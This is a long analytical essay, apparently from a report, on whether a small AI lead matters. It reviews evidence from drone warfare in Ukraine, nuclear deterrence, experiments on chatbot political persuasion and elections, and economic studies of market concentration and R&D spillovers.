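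According to Horowitz, how much a military gains by being first with AI depends on whether the most useful systems resemble commercial ones. If they do, as with software that recognizes objects in images, they will spread fast and being first will bring little lasting advantage. Armies will then have AI of similar quality and may try to win with larger numbers of machines. If the most useful systems have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole military operation at machine speed, rivals will find them harder to copy and the first mover will gain more.

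He was writing about narrow systems built for specific tasks. The general-purpose models that have appeared since do not fit neatly into either future. They are commercial products, but if a company keeps its best model to itself, rivals may find it as hard to copy as a secret weapon.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, thinks the main competition is over adopting AI. He points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for abnormally fast growth in military spending, often above 10 percent a year. By one estimate, AI research took up only 0.7 percent of the American defense budget in 2020. But he sees a danger that armies will hand more decisions to machines just to keep up with each other's speed, which could leave both sides with no relative advantage and less control over the fighting.

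In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre supposed that American AI companies were 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the American military was five or even ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI. In that case, he said, "that one-year advantage means nothing". This is too strong, because the lead remains if both militaries are equally slow to adopt AI. It disappears only if the Chinese military adopts AI at least a year faster, and Scharre does not think it is clear which country is faster.

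Captain Kyle Dotterrer makes a similar case in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, arguing that rivals can now replicate a laboratory's breakthrough in months or even weeks. The physics of nuclear weapons has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built them, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI is easier to copy because researchers publish their methods and release open-weight models, and chips are on sale around the world. Dotterrer therefore thinks whoever puts new models into service fastest will win. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

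He also gives reasons to doubt that the Army can keep up this pace. Many military systems have to run on ships or at forward bases with no reliable connection to a data center. The Army trains officers to adapt AI to military problems, but those officers have had worse promotion prospects than their peers, and some leave. His case for rapid copying is strongest for published work. His main examples are a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and DeepSeek's R1, which built on published Western techniques. These examples are weaker evidence about models that companies never release.

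Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, go further and call the race to deploy ever more powerful models "the wrong race". They think an army needs good data, a model that is good enough and a way to build it into an operational system. Projects often fail because one unit collects the data, another builds the model and a third is supposed to use it. As evidence, they note that small specialized models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's much more powerful Mythos model. That may be good enough for a defender, but an attacker gains little from finding a flaw that someone else has already found and had fixed.

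An army with better data could keep a lead even when its rivals have the same AI models. High-quality training data on warfare is scarce, and an army that has spent years fighting with drones has footage that its rivals cannot download.

### AI in the war in Ukraine

The best-documented use of AI in recent fighting is guiding small drones to their targets. Pilots normally steer these drones by radio, but jamming can cut the signal near the end of the flight. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target while still connected, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone toward it. Expensive weapons have had similar guidance since the 1970s, but in Ukraine, engineers put it on cheap drones, often using open-source software.

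CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones could now take one or two. The evidence is weak because it comes from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to give high figures, and not from a controlled comparison. A strike also counted as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

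At first, few drones had this guidance. Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with it in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest hit 15 percent, guidance alone would raise the average to 45 percent, three times the old rate. The rest of the twelve-fold increase would have to come from building more drones.

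AI guidance may also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. Biddle observed that advanced weapons often need better-trained soldiers, which widens that gap, but CSIS found that a soldier could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. If AI does the difficult part of the job, an army with less training can get more out of its weapons.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described an active race between Russia and Ukraine to develop AI drones. According to CSIS, either side could copy the other's hardware within weeks, but encryption made the software much harder to copy. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) states that by mid-2026 Russian electronic warfare had still not kept pace with Ukraine's self-guiding drones. By then, Ukraine's advantage had lasted at least a year, longer than most estimates of the gap between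 American and Chinese AI models.

By 2026, Ukraine was also using AI-guided drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometers against Russian supply trucks far behind the front. RSIS reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026. That month, Russia lost more territory than it gained for the first time in years. RSIS links the two, and the timing suggests a connection. But 130 strikes is only about four a day along a very long front, although analysts may have missed many others. The Russian advance could also have slowed for other reasons, and nobody has estimated how much ground Russia would have held without the strikes.

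Russia had already shown that attacks on supply roads could work. In the summer of 2025, Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, according to a Ukrainian serviceman cited by the Institute for the Study of War. Ukrainian troops had to carry some supplies on foot.

Ukraine's jamming shows how an advantage can erode. In 2025, many Russian guided bombs missed because Ukraine interfered with their satellite navigation. Russia then replaced the bombs' 4-element antennas with 16-element ones, which are better at separating satellite signals from jamming. *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (Texty.org.ua, 2026) compared satellite images of two areas near the front. In 2025, bombs hit treelines, one of the main targets there, 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have. In 2026, that ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5. The improvement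 came from better antennas, not AI, and took Russia about a year. Even with more accurate bombs, Russian forces in the area advanced only about 10 kilometers a year.

Air defenses also limit what drones can do. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Ukrainian officers told its researchers that about 10 percent of drones reach well-defended sites in Russia. Ukraine has had more success by choosing targets that Russia cannot spare the defenses to protect.

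Drones have also made it harder to turn a local success into a breakthrough. Scharre explains that each side can see the other's troops gathering for an attack and prepare for it, which helps keep the front static. Horowitz notes a similar pattern with the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides did.

### AI in American operations and cyberattacks

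There appear to be no comparable public figures for the AI models that American forces use. The Pentagon has told its forces to measure how quickly they adopt AI, but this does not show how AI affects the fighting. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement explains the hurry but is not evidence that faster adoption has won anything.

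An older American program produced a large, measurable gain in speed. In 2007, the National Security Agency began combining intercepted communications, satellite images and reports from raids in Iraq to help troops find roadside bombs. Grossman and Goldman write that the program cut the time needed to get information to soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes, but they do not say how many attacks it prevented.

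Cyber operations are different because AI can do much of the work without factories, fuel or trained pilots. A lead of a few weeks may be enough to use a new method before the other side knows about it. Scharre sees good arguments both that AI will help defenders and that it will help attackers. Better AI can find flaws for defenders to fix and may write software with fewer flaws. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and attackers can risk using unpredictable AI systems that defenders would not dare to run on their own networks. A small lead is probably more useful in cyber operations than on the ground, but its value still depends on how soon defenders act.

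### Nuclear retaliation as a limit

Between nuclear powers, even a large conventional advantage can achieve only limited aims. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. Such a country might still lose ships, aircraft or a disputed island to a rival with better AI. But a rival that threatened the country's survival would risk losing its own cities, which no advantage in drones would offset.

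To remove this limit, AI would have to help one country disarm the other almost completely. It would need to find submarines and mobile launchers that crews work hard to hide, and help destroy them all before they could fire. Alternatively, it could disable the systems that pass on launch orders, or help missile defenses intercept any missiles that survived.

Suppose a country has 200 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. Even with a 99.9 percent success rate per launcher, the chance that at least one survives is 18 percent. Only about a tenth of Ukraine's drones reach well-defended sites. A disarming attack would use very different weapons, but the comparison gives some idea of how far AI-assisted weapons now are from the reliability it would need.

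This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. That would no longer hold if a single method could locate every submarine, or if a flaw in the command network could stop every launch. A lead in AI could then suddenly become decisive after years of seeming to make little difference. The attacker would still have to trust a plan it had never been able to test in full.

Experts disagree about whether AI could do this. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would make nuclear deterrence useless, while Patell and Guest doubt that any state could make retaliation tolerable. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people. Horowitz thought one country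 was unlikely to get far enough ahead in AGI to secure its position before others caught up. No past technology has let any country disarm a major nuclear power, so experts can argue only from how submarines, sensors and software work. The doubters seem to have the better case about AI like today's, but their case is weaker for AI that could do decades of military research in a few years.

Deterrence could fail long before AI made a disarming attack possible. A government that feared losing its launchers might fire at the first warning of an attack, and warnings can be wrong. In 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Scharre doubts that engineers could train an AI system to make such judgments reliably, because there are no data on real surprise nuclear attacks.

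Smaller wars can also happen despite nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none but regularly strikes targets inside nuclear-armed Russia. Scharre's main worry about Taiwan is that Chinese leaders might believe their technology could keep American forces away while they invaded. They could believe this without an advantage large enough to defeat the United States, or without any advantage at all.

### How decisive small edges have been

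A small technological lead did not decide any of these wars by itself. Germany won in France with a new way of fighting, and the Coalition's low-casualty victory in 1991 depended on Iraqi mistakes as well as a large technical advantage. In Ukraine, even a roughly fivefold increase in the hit rate of some drones did not produce a rapid breakthrough. If a slightly better model raised the hit rate by another 10 percent, the effect on such a long war would be hard to detect.

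However, the war in Ukraine is a poor guide to what a small lead could do in a short war. Russia needed about a year to make its bombs accurate again, and a short war could end before the side that is behind has time to adapt. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The most dangerous lead would be one that made a new way of fighting possible. Large swarms of drones that coordinate their own attacks might do that, but CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukraine was still testing them only in small experiments.

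## What elections and persuasion experiments show

A long war gives the weaker side time to catch up, but an election ends on a fixed day and gives the whole office to whoever is ahead. A small edge in AI could therefore matter more in an election than on a battlefield. Some margins have been tiny:

- In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million.
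- In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 43,000 votes. If Donald Trump had won all three, the Electoral College would have been tied.
- In 2017, two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates tied at 11,608 votes each. Officials drew the winner's name from a bowl, and his seat gave Republicans a 51–49 majority.

The results in Florida and Virginia were so close that almost anything could have changed them, including the weather, but most races are not nearly as close. How much AI matters depends on how many votes it can move and whether the other side can use it to move as many back.

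### How well AI persuades people who agree to talk

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a large study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the election experiments, they randomly assigned people to a short text conversation with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

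PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in the United States, about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. A commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone can warm to a candidate by 4 points and still vote for the other one. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a 500-person experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure. Voters probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

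The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered policy issues. Each of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversation was about 40 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote.

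*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including competitive debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people. Neither of the studies above made that comparison. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

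| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

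When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In all these experiments, people had signed up for the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

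Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. But the covert chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, so its effect may have been small because people seldom discuss that subject with a chatbot, rather than because hidden arguments work poorly.

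### How much a better model adds

If both campaigns can use AI, differences between AI models matter more than the difference between AI and people. The *Science* study estimated how much various improvements add to a model's persuasiveness.

| Improvement | Additional shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
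| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Even a tenfold lead in computing power adds only about 15 percent to the 10.6-point persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the frontier models of the time. A campaign could gain more by changing its instructions to the model, but a rival could copy those instructions in minutes. Among models that companies had already trained for conversation, computing power had no reliable link to persuasiveness.

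A follower can also catch up by training a model to persuade. Adding the software that picks replies raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a powerful organization could keep a better training method to itself. That would give it a lead in persuasion even if it didn't have the most capable model overall.

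These estimates come from models available by May 2025. The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by about 13 points, only slightly more than the best model in the *Science* study, although the issues and instructions differed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven frontier models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A campaign using Grok could close that gap by paying to use Claude, unless Anthropic refused access.

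### Persuading people to act against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts this among their predictions that are already false or soon will be.

Most of the experiments cannot test the prediction, because participants lost nothing by changing their rating of a policy or candidate. The victory over the debaters, the results from the American, Canadian and Polish elections, and the eight-week study are therefore not evidence for or against it.

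An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. The result counts against the prediction because participants gave up real money and Claude clearly outperformed trained people.

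The experiment is not strong enough to refute the claim. Participants could lose at most a pound, and many people are glad to have given money to a children's charity. When the researchers offered them another bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A convincing test would need much higher stakes, which would be hard to arrange ethically.

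The experiments are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, which treated chess as a special case because speed matters so much there. Speed also gave the AI its advantage in these text conversations. The debaters may have been about as persuasive as a person can be when typing a short paragraph every 95 seconds, but the AI did not have that limit.

### From a conversation to a vote

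*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it. The experiments mostly measure acceptance, because participants have already agreed to talk.

Outside experiments, few people agree to discuss politics with an AI. Yale researchers ran Facebook ads offering people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,000 people the ads reached, 73 stayed for at least two exchanges, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. Campaign texts do slightly better. Nearly 71,000 texts had a 2 percent response rate, according to figures CMOtech reports from companies selling the service.

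Suppose that 1 million people will vote in a close race between A and B, and that only A has a chatbot. The example makes these assumptions:

1. A's campaign texts all 1 million voters.
2. Two percent reply and have a full conversation, which makes 20,000 people.
3. Half of them already support A, so the chatbot can win over 10,000.
4. It persuades 5 percent of those, or 500 people, to switch from B to A.
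5. A third of them still hold their new view on election day, which leaves 167.

Each switch takes a vote from B and gives it to A, so the margin moves by 333 votes. In an electorate the size of Florida's in 2000, the margin would move by about 2,000 votes under the same assumptions, nearly four times Bush's lead. But nobody knows beforehand which race will be that close. If A starts level with B and the uncertainty in A's vote share has a standard deviation of 3 points, the chatbot raises A's chance of winning by only about 0.2 percentage points.

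If A's campaign held all its chatbot conversations in the last few days before the election, it might keep nearly all 500 switched votes. But that number assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation, which is optimistic, and the 5 percent is a guess. No experiment has followed people from a chatbot conversation to a verified vote.

The result changes if B has a chatbot too.

| Situation | Votes switched to A, minus those switched to B | Change in margin |
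|---|---|---|
| Only A has a chatbot | 167 | 333 |
| Both have equally good chatbots | 0 | 0 |
| Both have one, and A's is 15 percent more persuasive | 25 | 50 |
| Both have one, and A's gets twice as many replies | 167 | 333 |

The 15 percent advantage is roughly what ten times as much training compute would provide. It is worth 50 votes in a million, much less than reaching twice as many people.

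The two chatbots' effects might not cancel out exactly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that AI attempts to make them more confident failed. A campaign may therefore find it easier to unsettle its opponent's supporters than to reassure its own. If both campaigns did this, both sides' supporters would become less sure of their choice, and the side whose voters were more easily discouraged could lose.

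Using a chatbot may also annoy voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to judge different kinds of campaign contact. Participants judged contact more harshly when it tried to persuade and when it used AI.

Reminders to vote may win more votes than persuasion. Ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. If A's campaign sent reminders to 500,000 of its own supporters with the same effect, it would gain 1,250 votes, nearly four times what it gained from the chatbot.

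### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the November 2026 elections, with Republicans spending about 90 percent of it. He argues that if the ads had worked well, they should have produced a late swing to Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races.

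This is good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one, because polls that miss by 4 points cannot detect a shift of a few hundredths of a point like the one in the example. An ad made with AI also cannot answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

Campaigns also used chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used AI to text voters, although he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). He had also drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people did not want. He was likely to lose with or without the texts, so we cannot judge from his result whether they gained him any votes.

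A Republican strategist explained in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. The AI's speed therefore doesn't help get the first reply. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7 percent of voters answered, although 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Those who stayed received far more argument than participants in most experiments, but so few people could change the result only in an extremely close race.

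Both American parties seem to have used AI. In a 2026 member survey by the AAPC, the trade association of American political consultants, Republican consultants were only 8 or 9 points ahead of Democratic ones in using AI. Most consultants still used it for internal tasks, such as summarizing research. This may save money or let a small team do more, but it does little to change either party's chance of winning if both benefit equally.

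### Covert influence campaigns

Governments that want to influence foreign voters can ignore many of the rules that bind campaigns, so their operations should show what determined users can do with AI. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that used its models. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

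These failures are weak evidence about what a better persuader could do. The report dates from 2024, when AI models were less persuasive than they are now, and the operators used a publicly available product. OpenAI can also describe only the operations it catches on its own services, so more successful ones may have gone undetected.

There is also no clear evidence that covert posting about American policy works. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli, who cites this finding, doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this is only his impression.

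### Whoever controls the assistant

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but a company with a popular assistant already has an audience. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) projected that 15 percent of voters would look to chatbots for information about the midterms. In the electorate of 1 million, that would be 150,000 people. If half of them used the same assistant, its owner would need to change the vote of only 1 in 450 of these users to match A's texting campaign.

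This advantage does not depend on having the best model. A slightly worse assistant with 75,000 users could influence more votes than an excellent one that nobody uses. The advantage would also be harder for B to offset, because B could rent an equally good model but not the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has equal access to the best AI, the companies that supply it can gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

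David Rand, a senior author on both December 2025 studies, told reporters that people might change their minds if AI companies "put a thumb on the scale", according to Futurism. The slant would not require false statements, because accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand noted in comments published by AIhub. Users would struggle to notice it in a single answer, but researchers could look for it by asking the assistant the same questions about both candidates.

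In the eight-week experiment, covert arguments moved opinion by only 1 point, which is some reason to doubt that a slanted assistant would have much influence. But the users in that experiment may seldom have raised the subject themselves, as people do when they ask an assistant how to vote. These people's situation is somewhere between the covert chatbot and the open conversation, and nobody has yet measured how much a slanted answer would sway them.

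A party can also influence what AI assistants tell voters without owning an assistant. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which popular chatbots presented the Republican economic argument more coherently than the Democratic one. The study suggested that models reproduce a party's message better when the party repeats it consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. A party could gain an advantage this way, and its rival could respond by doing the same.

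## What markets show about private advantage and shared benefit

A company that comes second in a market keeps its customers, unlike a party that loses a race for a single seat. A company with 48 percent of the customers still makes about 48 percent of the sales.

Market share is zero-sum because shares always add up to 100 percent, but all sellers can increase their sales at once. Suppose company A sells $60 million of software a year and company B sells $40 million. Five years later, the market has tripled and the two split it evenly. Company A has lost 10 points of market share, but its sales have risen from $60 million to $150 million, and customers have much more software to use. A small advantage becomes dangerous to a rival when it makes nearly all customers choose the same seller, or when it grows from year to year.

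### When the slightly better seller takes most of the market

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. Suppose 20,000 people want to go to a concert and each hall seats 2,000. The best singer fills one hall, and the next nine fill the others. Once singers can sell recordings, the best one can serve all 20,000 listeners at almost no extra cost. If everyone agrees that she is slightly better and all the recordings cost the same, the other nine sell nothing.

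Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, summarizes the conditions this requires: sellers must be imperfect substitutes, so that several mediocre performances do not make up for a great one, and serving another customer must cost little, and less for better sellers. Perri argues that a few firms can also dominate markets without these features, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes Rosen's premise that stars are more talented. In Adler's theory, people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with others, so someone who becomes popular by luck can stay popular.

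AI meets Rosen's conditions only in part. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every answer uses computing power, so a developer that runs short of chips cannot serve more customers, like a singer whose hall is full. Customers also disagree about which model is best, since one may write better code and another may be cheaper.

### Knowledge that spreads and customers who leave

A rival's research can hurt a company by taking its customers, or help it by producing knowledge the company can use. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) distinguished these effects by measuring how close each pair of firms was in technology and, separately, in the product market.

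Technological closeness compares the kinds of patents two firms hold. If Tᵢ lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class, the closeness of firms i and j is

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| |Tⱼ|)

Technological closeness is 1 if two firms divide their patents among patent classes in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Market closeness uses the same formula, but with the share of each firm's sales that comes from each industry. A firm's exposure to other firms' knowledge is the sum of their research and development (R&D) stocks, each multiplied by that firm's technological closeness to it. Its exposure to rivalry is calculated the same way, with market closeness in place of technological closeness.

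Suppose firm A has accumulated $1 billion of R&D, with 80 percent of its patents in chips and 20 percent in software. Firm B's patents are split 60–40 between the same fields, so the two firms' technological closeness is 0.94 and B is exposed to $940 million of useful knowledge from A. If A sells only to hospitals and B only to banks, B faces no competition from A. Firm C sells to the same hospitals as A but holds patents only in chemistry, so A's R&D threatens C's sales without giving C any useful knowledge. With data on many firms, researchers can estimate how each kind of exposure affects a firm's market value, patents and productivity.

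Growing demand in a field might also lead all its firms to spend more on R&D, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make R&D cheaper for some firms for reasons mostly unrelated to their prospects.

They found both effects, the spread of knowledge and the loss of customers, in American firms, but the spread of knowledge was much larger. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They put the return on extra R&D at 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm. They concluded that firms spend too little on R&D. If the loss of customers had outweighed the spread of knowledge, firms might have been spending too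 much, in what Lucking and colleagues call an "arms race".

This is strong evidence that competition through research usually leaves the whole economy better off. But the result is an average over many industries, and a particular firm can still lose. The data also end before the current AI boom, and much of the knowledge they cover was disclosed in patents. An AI company that keeps its methods secret and sells access to the results may pass on less knowledge to its rivals, though its customers still benefit.

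The best evidence so far on AI comes from workers who change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers as they moved among over 16,000 American companies. Firms became substantially more productive when other firms had invested in AI, because workers brought the knowledge with them. This supports the first half of Bloom and colleagues' result. A full comparison would also need to count the sales that firms lost because of other firms' AI investments.

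### Does AI favor firms that are already large?

In the 2010s, AI seemed to help the biggest firms most. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured AI use in American industries by the share of job postings that asked for AI skills. They compared growth in that share with changes in concentration (how far a few firms dominate sales) and markups (the gap between what firms charge and what production costs them). The table shows how much more concentration and markups rose in an industry where that share grew by one standard deviation more than in others.

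| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales share of the largest firm | 8 points | 0.1 points |
| Concentration index | 30% | 0.6% |
| Markup | 5% | 4% |

The link with concentration nearly disappeared after 2019. The later estimate is consistent with an effect of 2 or 3 points in either direction, but not with the earlier estimate of 8. The link with markups remained, so firms in industries that hired more AI workers still seemed to keep some of the gains.

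Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread this cost over more sales, so they adopt first and take customers from other firms. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put adoption at about 18 percent around the start of 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from now on.

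The prediction is less certain than it sounds. The calibrated model produces an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, not 18, which is almost exactly where concentration peaks. Adoption was also well below 15 percent for most of 2019 to 2025, when the model would still predict rising concentration. And job postings are a worse measure of AI use than they used to be, because a firm can now subscribe to a chatbot without hiring specialists.

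Other recent studies also give mixed evidence on whether AI favors large companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the largest 5 percent of public companies in an industry are 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for big organizations. But among adopters, larger companies use it less per employee. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) finds that companies patent more after installing AI products, and that the increase is not concentrated in large companies.

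*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, helps reconcile these results by separating firms that use AI from those that develop it. Using older, non-generative AI was associated with no significant increase in market power. Among developers, AI patents were associated with faster growth in markups, and sales were also more concentrated in industries where a few firms did most of the AI innovation. These are correlations, but they fit the distinction between a private lead and a tool that anyone can buy.

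### Why most companies see no effect on profit

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. AI may not yet have saved most companies much money, but competition could also keep even large savings from showing up in profits.

Suppose several companies sell a product for $100 that costs them $80 to make, and AI cuts the cost by $10. If only one company has AI, it can keep the old price and raise its profit from $20 to $30 per unit. If they all have it, competition may push the price down to $90, which returns each company's profit to $20 and gives customers the whole benefit. A company that refused to adopt AI would then earn only $10, so they would all need AI even though it made none of them more profitable. Two sides in a lawsuit are in a similar position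 when both get better tools, except that no customer receives the savings.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests that competition is not yet the main reason profits have not risen. Among America's largest listed companies, adoption has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, but with little effect on productivity. If companies were passing large savings on to customers, productivity should have risen even though profits did not. The study also finds that profitability followed a J-curve in companies that built AI deeply into their operations, falling at first and then rising. A company that starts early may therefore look worse than its rivals for a while, and a survey taken then would miss its later advantage.

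### Competition among AI developers

The AI industry is a good test of whether the best product takes over the market, because the best product keeps changing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which models offer the highest quality for their price. The number of developers with a model in that leading group rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. Customers have gained from this rivalry. Adjusted for quality, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, although a customer's total bill may still rise because AI agents do much more computing per task.

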